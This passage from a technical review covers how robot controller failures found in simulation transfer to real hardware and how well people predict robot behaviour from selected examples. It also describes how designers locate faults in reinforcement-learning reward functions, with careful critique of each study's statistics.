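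Fremont and colleagues drew 1,294 environments at random and ran them in a detailed simulation of the track. About 2% were unsafe. Using plots of the results, they picked seven by hand to run on the track: two unsafe environments, three "marginal" ones that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two with only safe neighbours. They left out a group of failures with long waits, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

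| Environment | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
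| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

On the track, 5 of the 8 runs in environments classed as unsafe were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, and 14 of the 15 runs in environments classed as safe were safe (93.3%). Each of the two environments classed as unsafe had at least one unsafe run. With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs in those environments could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent.

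Marginal 3, the exception among the safe environments, had a larger simulated distance than Safe 1, so the distance alone did not indicate a problem. Fremont and colleagues had classed it as marginal because similar settings led to failures.

The same outcome can also have different causes, so fixing one fault may leave another in place. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data and concluded that, in one run of Unsafe 1, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which led to the collision. In another unsafe run of the same environment, they blamed the planning software, which alternated between giving way and going first.

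### A learned controller on a real rover

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover that a neural network steers around a taped track using camera images. They left the track alone and added up to ten round patches of noise to the images. They searched for patches that altered few pixels but changed the network's steering as much as possible, on average, across 51 representative images.

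Sohail and colleagues tried 600 sets of patches in simulation, then tested 60 of them once each on the real rover. Half of the 60 had driven the simulated rover off the track. When simulation predicted a failure, the real rover failed 95% of the time, but simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. These figures imply that nearly half of the tested sets that were harmless in simulation drove the real rover off the track, and that about 70% of all 60 sets did. Always predicting failure would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of failure. The simulator measured the rover's distance from the centre of the road, while on the real track a failure required both front wheels to cross the line and the camera to lose sight of it.

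The two studies' results probably differ because their environments were not equally close to causing failure. In the car study, failures were rare, so a small timing error could easily turn an unsafe run into a safe one. The rover's harmless patches came from a search for harmful ones, and a slight change may have been enough to make many of them harmful. A tester therefore can't apply one study's confirmation rate to another without checking how each selected its tests.

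*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports more optimistic impressions from engineers at the robot maker ANYbotics, who used a search to test two experimental navigation algorithms. The engineers had little or no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and said the failures matched those seen on real robots. These are opinions, and the engineers may remember matches better than mismatches.

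### Predicting which conditions are hardest

Even if simulation gets individual outcomes wrong, a designer could use a correct ranking of conditions to choose which ones to test on hardware. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such a ranking without a physics simulator. They predicted how well two controllers, which had learned to grasp objects by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations, would perform under twelve changes: three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a different table height.

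For each change, an image-editing model altered 100 photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person. The method then compared the controller's internal representation of each edited image with its representations of normal images, and flagged the image if the difference exceeded a threshold. The prediction is simply

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged

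Both controllers succeeded in about 65% of normal rollouts, so Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images. If a change raises the flagged share to 90%, the predicted success rate falls to 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with at least 20 per controller and condition. The average error was 0.10 for one controller and 0.19 for the other. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They say that chance would produce errors of roughly this size with about 20 trials. However, with 20 trials, chance would give perfect predictions an average error of at most about 0.09. This is close to the first controller's 0.10, but much of the second's 0.19 must come from the method.

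The ranking was still useful. It predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would do more harm than having a person near the table, though a designer might expect the opposite. For one of the controllers, the new table height cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

When Majumdar and colleagues used real photographs of each condition instead of edited ones, the errors were no smaller, at 0.20 and 0.21. Unrealistic edits are therefore probably not the main source of error, although there were only about a fifth as many real photographs as edited ones. The assumption that unusual images lead to failure may contribute more. The method also cannot detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

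There is some evidence that physics simulators preserve order too. For the rover, the correlation between simulated and real times to failure was 0.617. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots to cross a course. Among 48 designs that crossed both in simulation and in reality, the rank correlation between simulated and real crossing times was 0.78. That figure excludes the designs that crossed only in simulation, which are the ones a tester most needs to identify.

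### Whether repairs carry over

Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, searches for varied environments in which a model often fails. They tested on a real arm whether fine-tuning with Q-DEG helps outside simulation. The two tasks were to grab the bowl at the centre of the table and to grab the bowl next to the plate. They trained the model π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, then used 832 simulated rollouts with each of Q-DEG, randomisation and failure-only search to find environments and collect training data. They also trained the base model for the same extra amount on the original demonstrations, so training time alone could not explain a difference.

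Each of the four models had 20 real trials on each of two tasks, 160 in total. A trial succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes. Zhao and colleagues report that the model fine-tuned with Q-DEG outperformed the other three. With 20 trials per model on each task, however, only a large difference in success rate can be distinguished from chance.

In the task with the plate, the gripper often ended up in an empty area to the upper right of the bowl with the base model, and to the lower right of the bowl with the model fine-tuned with failure-only search. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models had learned positions from their training data instead of learning to follow the bowl. The trials did not recreate the environments that Q-DEG had found, so they tested the repair but not whether those particular failures occur on the real arm.

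*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that changes the shape of the object instead of the scene. The search moves selected points on the object's surface, bends the rest to match, and keeps the shapes on which the controller fails most often in simulation. On a real arm, these shapes lowered the success rate from 90% to as little as 22.5%. Further training in simulation with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm also used to train the arm's controller in RoCUS, raised the rate to as much as 90% on the same shape. Of these studies, this one is the closest to reward design, because the repair uses reinforcement learning and tests on the real arm confirmed both the fault and the repair. But the quoted figures are the most extreme ones, and success on a shape used for training does not show that the controller can handle other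 difficult shapes.

To repair the controller, Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 real-world demonstrations in each of the three conditions where predicted performance was worst, which took about an hour per condition. After fine-tuning, success rates were two to seven times as high in those conditions and two to five times as high under other lighting and background colours. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so the gain may come more from the added variety in the data than from using the predictions to choose conditions.

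All three repairs gave the controller new training material rather than a new reward function. The results are weak evidence that a reward revised in simulation would also help on hardware, because a new reward function can change behaviour in every environment, including ones where the controller already worked well.

### Why simulation and hardware disagree

Contact is hard to simulate. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for simulating factory work, lists outcomes that depend on contact, such as whether a part fits into a tight pocket and whether a grasp holds. The framework also models the motors, because a simulated joint may deliver a force that the real motor cannot. Failures that depend mainly on geometry should transfer more easily from simulation to real robots. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), an algorithm placed boxes in the way of a real arm controlled by a motion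 planner, not a learned policy. A single box could force the arm onto a narrow path with larger joint movements, and the effects closely matched those in simulation.

Sensors add errors that a simulator may leave out. *Fail2Progress* (2025) reconstructs real failures in simulation to generate data for repairing the system. The repaired system did well on a real robot until the researchers added random noise to its point clouds, the sets of 3D points it uses to perceive objects.

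Timing errors arose on the test track because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate these from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues extracted the settings each run had actually used and simulated them five times. In the four runs with good position data, the largest deviation between the real and simulated paths was 5 to 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations with the same settings. Correcting the settings therefore did not close the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

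Human behavior is even harder to reproduce. The dummy moved in a straight line at a fixed speed, whereas a real pedestrian may jump back when a car creeps forward. Similarly, the simulated joystick user in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's study did not push harder when the arm got stuck, as a real user might.

### How a search exploits simulator errors

In a random test, simulator errors that make some environments look worse and others look better can partly cancel out. A search favours the ones that look worse. Suppose the simulated score of an environment is s = t + e, where t is the score on the real robot and e is the simulator's error. If t and e are independent, follow bell curves around zero and have standard deviations σₜ and σₑ, then the expected error in an environment with score s is

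expected e = s × σₑ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

With σₜ = 1 and σₑ = 0.5, the expected error is a fifth of the score s. The error averages zero over random environments, but in the highest-scoring of 1,000 environments, s is about 3.6 and the expected error is 0.7. In the highest-scoring of a million, these rise to 5.4 and 1.1. An efficient search reaches such scores with fewer rollouts, but it selects for error in the same way.

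A simulator's actual errors can be much less regular than a bell curve. If the simulator lets the arm's hand sink slightly into the divider and then forces the two apart, it may produce a jerk far greater than any the real arm could make. A search for jerky movements would then return this error repeatedly. An archive offers some protection, because an error that affects only some combinations of characteristics does not affect the other cells.

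*RoboBuilder* is consistent with this problem. When its agent ran on the language model Opus 5.5, only 67% of the designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course, and six failed. After one round of feedback from the real tests, the share rose to 83%. The failures don't prove that the agent had exploited errors in the simulator, because an inaccurate simulator would pass some bad designs even if the designs were chosen at random. A better test would check whether the designs with the highest simulated scores fail on hardware more often than the other designs that passed.

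### Checking a found environment on hardware

A designer can check a suspicious environment before revising a reward function because of it:

1. Rerun it in simulation with slightly different friction, timing and sensor noise. If the behaviour disappears after a tiny change, it may be a simulator error, although the controller could also be very sensitive there.
2. Recreate it on the robot and run it several times. Unsafe 1 was unsafe in only half of its track runs. A single run would miss a failure like that half the time, while four independent runs would all miss it only 6% of the time.
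3. Test small variations, such as a target one centimetre to the side, and include neighbours that were safe in simulation. Marginal 3 shows why those matter.
4. Measure the settings that the robot actually faced and simulate them again, as Fremont and colleagues did.

Testing five environments plus three variations of each, with four runs per setting, takes 80 runs. On the test track, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs, so 80 runs would take them about two days. A robot arm that takes a minute per run would finish in 80 minutes, not counting resets.

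Neither the rover study nor the test-track study shows whether search finds more failures on real hardware than random testing does. On the real rover, Sohail and colleagues tested only the patches their search had found, because hardware runs took so long. The test-track failures came from random sampling. To compare the two methods, testers would have to run equal numbers of random environments and environments found by search on the same robot.

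## Experiments on whether selected examples help people predict a robot

A designer who has seen a fault, in simulation or on hardware, still has to work out what it implies for environments they have not seen. Several experiments have tested how well people do this. Participants watch examples of a robot's behaviour, chosen by a different method for each group, and then answer questions about new situations. The robot's actual behaviour determines the right answers.

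### Measures of understanding

Experiments may ask participants to pick the robot's real continuation from several videos, draw the path they expect it to take, say whether it will succeed, or choose the better of two controllers. Scores are meaningful only relative to chance, which is 33% with three videos and far lower when people draw a whole path. Some experiments ask whether participants would take control from the robot, but this measures prediction less directly, because a cautious person may take over even when they expect the robot to succeed.

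Many studies also ask people how much they trust the robot or how satisfied they are with the examples, but these ratings can't replace a prediction test. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared ways of showing people how a controller had changed. Two groups gave almost the same average satisfaction ratings, 4.98 and 4.90, but one judged 42% of harmful changes correctly and the other 73%.

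### Critical states

A state is the situation at one moment of a rollout, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a road. In most states, it hardly matters what the robot does next. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the critical states, where the choice of action matters most to the controller. They give two definitions, and a state is critical if

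entropy: −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

or

value gap: (largest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions) > t

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is its estimate of the future reward after that action, and t is a threshold. Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right. On an empty road the three values of Q might be 10, 10 and 9.7, so the gap between the largest value and the mean is 0.1. If the car ahead brakes and only the left lane is free, the values might be 10, 1 and 1, and the gap is 6.

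The entropy definition works only if the controller acts randomly wherever doing so loses little reward. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training algorithm that adds a reward bonus for randomness. They found the value gap more reliable in practice, because a controller can get the bonus without really varying its behaviour, for example by exploiting the way the simulator cuts off extreme commands.

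Their main experiment had 60 online participants and two controllers for a simulated car, both trained by reinforcement learning. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640. The worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each controller, another saw a one-minute rollout of each, and a third saw how each acted in random states. To avoid showing ten versions of the same scene, Huang and colleagues took the most critical tenth of 10,000 time steps, grouped these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

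Participants then rated how likely they were to take control in various situations. Those who had seen critical states said they were more likely to take control from the worse controller than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the controllers. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The p-value of 0.001 is probably too small, since the analysis uses 840 answers from 60 people, and one person's answers about the same car are likely to be related.

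People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either car. Some of this extra trust may have been misplaced, because the test included two situations that the worse controller was known to get wrong.

### Errors that a controller does not flag

A controller's own estimates determine which of its states count as critical. If a car has not learned that red lights matter, its Q values for stopping and driving on are similar, so no red light appears among its critical states, and the viewer has to notice the absence.

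Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong. They built the sets of critical states by hand, so that each contained at most one error. When a set showed the paddle making a wrong move, people trusted the controller much less than when the set was correct (p < 0.0001). When a set left out a critical state, which suggested that the paddle would miss balls coming from above, trust did not fall. People who saw a set with a missing or superfluous critical state took control slightly more often, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even after seeing a correct set, almost half the participants took control in a situation that the paddle could handle.

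Showing more states would make an omission easier to spot, but *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) warns that it may overload the viewer.

Another weakness of critical states for debugging a reward function is that, although they can reveal that a controller has learned its reward badly, they are much less likely to reveal that the reward lacks a term. Q estimates the proxy reward, so it carries over any omission in that reward. If the simulated arm loses no reward by passing one centimetre from the divider, its Q values for a close pass and a wide one are about the same, and the value gap does not identify the moment before a close pass as critical.

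### Varied starting states

Critical states also come only from situations that the robot already encounters. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether people predict better after seeing the robot in unfamiliar ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the controller in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
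2. Let a second controller, the exploration policy, move the robot somewhere new.
3. Hand control back to the original controller and record what it does.
4. Show people the recordings.

The robot travels to each new state, so the state must be reachable, whereas some of the pictures that Rupprecht and colleagues generated showed unreachable states. Normally the exploration policy would have to be learned, but Frost and colleagues could hand-code it because their environment was a simple grid of four connected rooms. Their policy picked a reachable position uniformly at random and sent the robot there. This let them test whether varied examples help people without also testing how well an algorithm explores. The experiment does not show whether a learned exploration policy could find equally varied states for a real robot.

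Each online participant watched ten trajectories. One group saw random rollouts from the usual starting room, another saw rollouts from that room containing the ten states with the lowest entropy, and a third saw rollouts from the varied states. Participants then answered ten questions on one of two tasks. In the behaviour task, the robot started in a different room, where it usually failed, and participants had to pick its real continuation from three videos. Frost and colleagues made the other two videos with hand-designed controllers, one that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the performance task, participants predicted whether the robot would succeed from a given position.

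| Examples shown | Correct in the behaviour task | Correct in the performance task |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4.0% (10 people) | 63.2% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 14.6% (10 people) | 64.1% (17 people) |
| Varied starting states | 36.4% (10 people) | 69.0% (21 people) |

Varied starting states gave significantly better results in the behaviour task, but 36.4% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The other two groups scored far below chance. These participants had never seen the robot in the test room, and many probably chose the video in which it succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that people tended to assume that a robot that does well in one situation does well everywhere. People who saw the varied examples seem to have dropped that belief without learning what the robot would do instead.

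The differences in the performance task were not statistically significant, although groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Every group also scored poorly. Each of the two controllers in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "failure" would score about 75%, more than any group did.

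In *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) brought together the work on critical and varied states and concluded that varied states are more effective when the test environments differ from the training environments. The results of Frost and colleagues support this for one of two tasks.

They also provide little evidence about search. Frost and colleagues randomly selected both the varied states and the rollouts to show, so in effect they compared random tests from a narrow environment distribution with random tests from a wide one. A designer could get the same benefit by widening the distribution, without a search algorithm.

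### Demonstrations chosen from what the viewer believes

The same example may be informative to one person but not to another, depending on what they already believe about the robot's reward function, so some research models those beliefs. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) selected driving examples meant to let people infer what the car was optimising, and concluded that researchers needed better models of how people extrapolate from examples.

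In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) update their model of the viewer after every demonstration. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud, and the viewer knows the step penalty but not the mud penalty. The robot first takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, so the viewer learns that the mud penalty is at least 2 points. The viewer may now expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid another patch. If it walks through the mud instead, the viewer learns that the penalty is at most 4 points.

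In general, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as steps and mud patches, and each demonstration rules out some weights. Lee and colleagues write this as

w · (feature totals on the robot's path − feature totals on the path the viewer expected) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights. In the example, the robot crosses one patch in five steps when the viewer expected nine steps and no mud. With m as the weight of mud, m − 5 ≥ −9, so m is at least −4. The algorithm samples many weights that the viewer might still believe in, works out the path that each would lead the viewer to expect, and shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights. It repeats this until no demonstration would narrow them further.

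The experiment had 216 online participants, and the analysis excluded four. Each participant saw five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid worlds. Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the reward, but not the features' weights. Participants then drew the robot's best path in six new environments per grid world, two easy, two medium and two hard. An environment counted as hard if few of the weights that a viewer might consider plausible would lead to the right path. The comparison method chose demonstrations without modelling the viewer's beliefs. Half the participants in each condition received the features a few at a time.

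| Choice of demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Comparison method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Modelling beliefs raised scores on the hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered them on the easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), with no significant effect overall. Participants also found the belief-based demonstrations more mentally demanding. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect by itself. However, the entire drop in easy-test scores came from the group that saw belief-based demonstrations without this gradual introduction, so surprising examples may work better once people know the basics.

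The gain on hard tests is encouraging because a designer can already predict the easy cases. But the robots in this experiment always took the best path for their reward, which an algorithm can calculate exactly in a small grid. A learned controller often does not maximise its reward. If a robot walks through mud because of a quirk of training, a viewer who assumes it is maximising its reward will wrongly conclude that the reward penalises mud only slightly.

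### Goals that people read into behaviour

People also infer goals that a reward function does not contain. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 9 people a simulated character learning to cross a frozen lake through reinforcement learning. Some inferred that its goal was to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward function did not include safety.

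One robot in a follow-up with 34 people learned to push a box of medication across a table. Its reward depended on distance and included a large bonus for delivery. Although Hilpert and colleagues had explained the reward beforehand, some participants still thought the robot was trying to place the box safely for the patient. The study collected people's interpretations but did not test their predictions, so it does not show how much such beliefs mislead people.

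This kind of mistake could keep a designer from noticing a missing reward term. If the simulated arm stays well away from the divider in a few rollouts, the designer may assume that it has learned to avoid obstacles, even though the targets in those rollouts didn't bring it close.

### Erroneous examples

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to correct it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis posted online in August 2026, used this method to teach people how robots behave in two grid worlds. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and then answered practice questions. A control group predicted the robot's path, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third group saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in an earlier study. Participants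 took a test straight away, and 30 of them returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The practice format had no significant effect on the number of correct paths in the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the delayed one (p = 0.87), or on the change between them (p = 0.59). Narayan nevertheless suggests in the thesis's abstract that explanations and erroneous examples improve retention, because the average scores of those two groups rose between the tests while the control group's fell. With only 8 to 12 people per group in the delayed test, chance could easily produce that pattern. Narayan estimates that a proper test needs at least 20 people per group and possibly 40.

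The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mostly about the costs and rewards of features, as the model used by Lee and colleagues assumes. Those 15 generally predicted better than the others, although people who are good at the task may be more likely to reason that way.

### Judging whether an update helped

Designers often need to know whether a change has made a controller better or worse. Solomon and colleagues studied this with 280 online participants in a grid world where a simulated agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its actions. The system then proposed a replacement from a set of six controllers trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the candidate that agreed best with the corrections. Three groups saw the old and new controllers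 side by side and decided which to keep:

- The same-board group saw them on the board where they had given their corrections.
- The random-board group saw them on a board drawn from a pool of 18.
- The contrast group saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In this group, only 65% of the updates improved the average score over the 18 boards.

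The contrast group was significantly better than every other group at choosing the controller with the higher average score over the 18 boards. Its advantage was largest when the update was harmful. It then chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, whose members often accepted harmful updates. The same-board group was better at judging whether an update had helped on the board they were looking at, and gave higher ratings for how clearly the examples showed the effect of their feedback.

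This result is the strongest evidence among these experiments that a carefully chosen environment helps people more than a random one. The random boards were a fair comparison because they came from the same 18 boards used to determine which controller was better. The result also supports Zhou and colleagues' suggestion to look for environments where two versions of a controller behave differently.

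However, Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board only because they had the true reward as a formula, which they also showed to participants. A designer debugging a proxy reward doesn't have that formula. If they pick the environment where the proxy scores differ most, they may miss a change that the proxy doesn't measure. They could compare a behaviour function such as jerk instead, but none of these experiments tested whether that works as well.

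### Differences from a reward designer's task

Most of these experiments used grid worlds or simple games, with members of the public recruited online. Frost and colleagues suggest that their participants had little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study the robot. Engineers may learn more from the same examples, or may already know what the examples show. Qian and Unhelkar point out that research on summarising a robot's behaviour has mostly used simulated robots, and they developed an interface that lets people interact with a physical one.

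The selection methods also differ from the searches described earlier. Critical states are moments from existing rollouts, and Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations to teach a known reward. RoCUS and the archive methods instead choose whole environments to discover behaviour that nobody has seen. RoCUS had no user study, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about it. A later section covers an experiment with robotics experts that is closer to the intended use.

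Reward designers also differ from Lee and colleagues' participants, who had to work out an unknown reward from behaviour. Designers have written the reward and want to know what behaviour it produces. Knowing the formula might help them interpret an example, or it might lead them to see only what they meant the robot to learn.

A search returns faults more often than they occur in use, so its examples could also lead a designer to overestimate how common a fault is. None of these experiments asked participants to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

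## Studies of how designers revise rewards and locate faults

A designer who understands a fault in a controller still has to decide what to change. The reward function may favour the wrong behaviour, or it may be sound and training may have gone wrong. Rewriting a sound reward function wastes a training run and can introduce a new fault.

Designers mostly write reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people design reward functions by trial and error.

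### How 30 practitioners designed a reward

The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had one hour to train an agent in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings.

Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the true measure exactly, and every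 available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants adjusted the numbers to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also the best by the true measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants therefore submitted a reward that was right in the easy layouts but wrong in the hardest ones.

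The participants could easily have missed this, because the layout changed at random with each new agent. Opposite corners make up 4 of the 12 possible layouts, so someone who trained only one agent with a reward had about a one-in-three chance of testing that reward on the harder kind. A designer could test all 12 layouts without needing a search, but a robot usually has far too many possible environments to test them all.

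### Scoring each step alone

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them set the rewards by ranking how good each state was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider ranking states this way the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on the transcripts, not on a comparison of the two groups' results.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, although no single number looks absurd. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid. The agent walks there in nine steps at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each until it gets thirsty, and walks back in nine steps at −1 each. It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per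 step, and less if it gets thirsty on the way there. If it stays at the water, it earns between 0.17 and 0.3 per step, depending on whether it can get thirsty while it drinks.

Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. This reward worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but the best strategy was to stay hungry when they were in opposite corners.

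### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, training ten agents for each reward and setting. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger throughout training, then compared the rankings between settings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

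The correlation was 0.11 between two learning rates and 0.04 to 0.12 between discount factors. The discount factor is a number below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward once for each step until the reward arrives. One reward function produced about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of 400,000, at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. A similar comparison of four algorithms, including PPO, used 107 rewards that the participants had written and gave correlations of −0.08 to 0.25.

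These low correlations probably overstate the problem. Averages over ten agents are noisy, which weakens any correlation, and the score counts slow learning as well as bad final behaviour. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparisons with up to 1,000 agents, and the differences remained.

The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Of 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A lead of only four steps per 200-step episode counted as better, but some leads were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

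A designer who changes the reward and the algorithm's settings at the same time cannot tell which change removed a fault. Even if the designer changes only the reward, the fault may return after a later change to the settings.

### Locating the fault

To tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, the designer can use the current reward function to score the bad trajectory and a better one from the same environment. If the bad trajectory scores higher, the reward is at fault, because even perfect training would favour the wrong behaviour. If the better one scores higher, the training is at fault, because the controller has failed to learn something that would have earned it more reward. The better trajectory can come from a planner, an older controller or a person steering the robot.

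Suppose a robot crosses a room with a person in it, and its reward is

reward = −(seconds taken) − k × (seconds near a person)

The direct path takes 10 seconds, 3 of them near the person. A detour takes 14 seconds and avoids the person completely. The designer wants the detour, but the robot takes the direct path.

At k = 1, the reward is at fault because it scores the direct path (−13) above the detour (−14). At k = 2, the direct path scores −16 and the detour still scores −14, so the reward favors the detour. If a robot trained with k = 2 still takes the direct path, the fault lies in training, and raising k further is the wrong repair.

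Suppose the robot also has to get through a narrow corridor where a person is standing. Passing takes 12 seconds, all near the person. A rollout ends after 30 seconds, so a robot that waits throughout scores −30.

| k | Direct path | Detour | Passing in the corridor | Waiting in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 | −14 | −24 | −30 |
| 1.4 | −14.2 | −14 | −28.8 | −30 |
| 2 | −16 | −14 | −36 | −30 |

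At k = 2, waiting scores higher than passing, so the robot waits forever. The robot takes the detour only if 10 + 3k > 14, which requires k > 4/3. It passes only if 12 + 12k < 30, which requires k < 1.5. Only values of k between 4/3 and 1.5 work in both environments.

Raising k from 1 to 2 fixed the robot's behavior in the room but broke it in the corridor. A designer therefore has to retest each revision on all the environments found earlier, including those where the robot behaved well. Rescoring stored trajectories takes almost no computing time, so the designer can rescore a whole archive before retraining. The retrained controller then has to run in the same environments, because it may do something that none of the stored trajectories shows.

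Each environment adds a constraint, much like the constraints that Lee and colleagues used to model a viewer's beliefs. Sometimes no value of k satisfies them all. In another room, the desired detour might take 5 extra seconds to avoid 3 seconds near a person, which requires k to be above 5/3. No single k suits all three environments, so the designer has to add a term or change one, for example by making the penalty depend on how close the robot gets.

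### Limits of the test

The scores must use the same discount factor as training. A common choice is 0.99 per step, which is about 0.9 per second at ten steps per second. If the robot on the direct path is near the person from the fifth to the seventh second, the detour scores higher for any k above 0.67. Discounting also gives later penalties less weight, which makes waiting in the corridor more attractive, so passing scores higher than waiting only if k is below 0.33. No k therefore works in both environments, although 1.4 seemed to work when the scores were undiscounted.

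If the bad trajectory scores higher in the test, the reward is wrong, provided the robot is physically able to follow the better one. A higher score for the better trajectory shows only that the reward ranks those two correctly, because a third may score higher than both, as waiting does in the corridor.

A training fault can also have several causes. The controller may lack a sensor to detect the person, or it may have trained in too few such rooms. The difference in reward may also be too small to learn from. At k = 1.4, the detour leads by only 0.2 points out of 14, so changing the reward to widen the gap could help even though the current reward ranks the two paths correctly.

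### Comparing a reward with a human ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend this kind of comparison from one pair of trajectories to many. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

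P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

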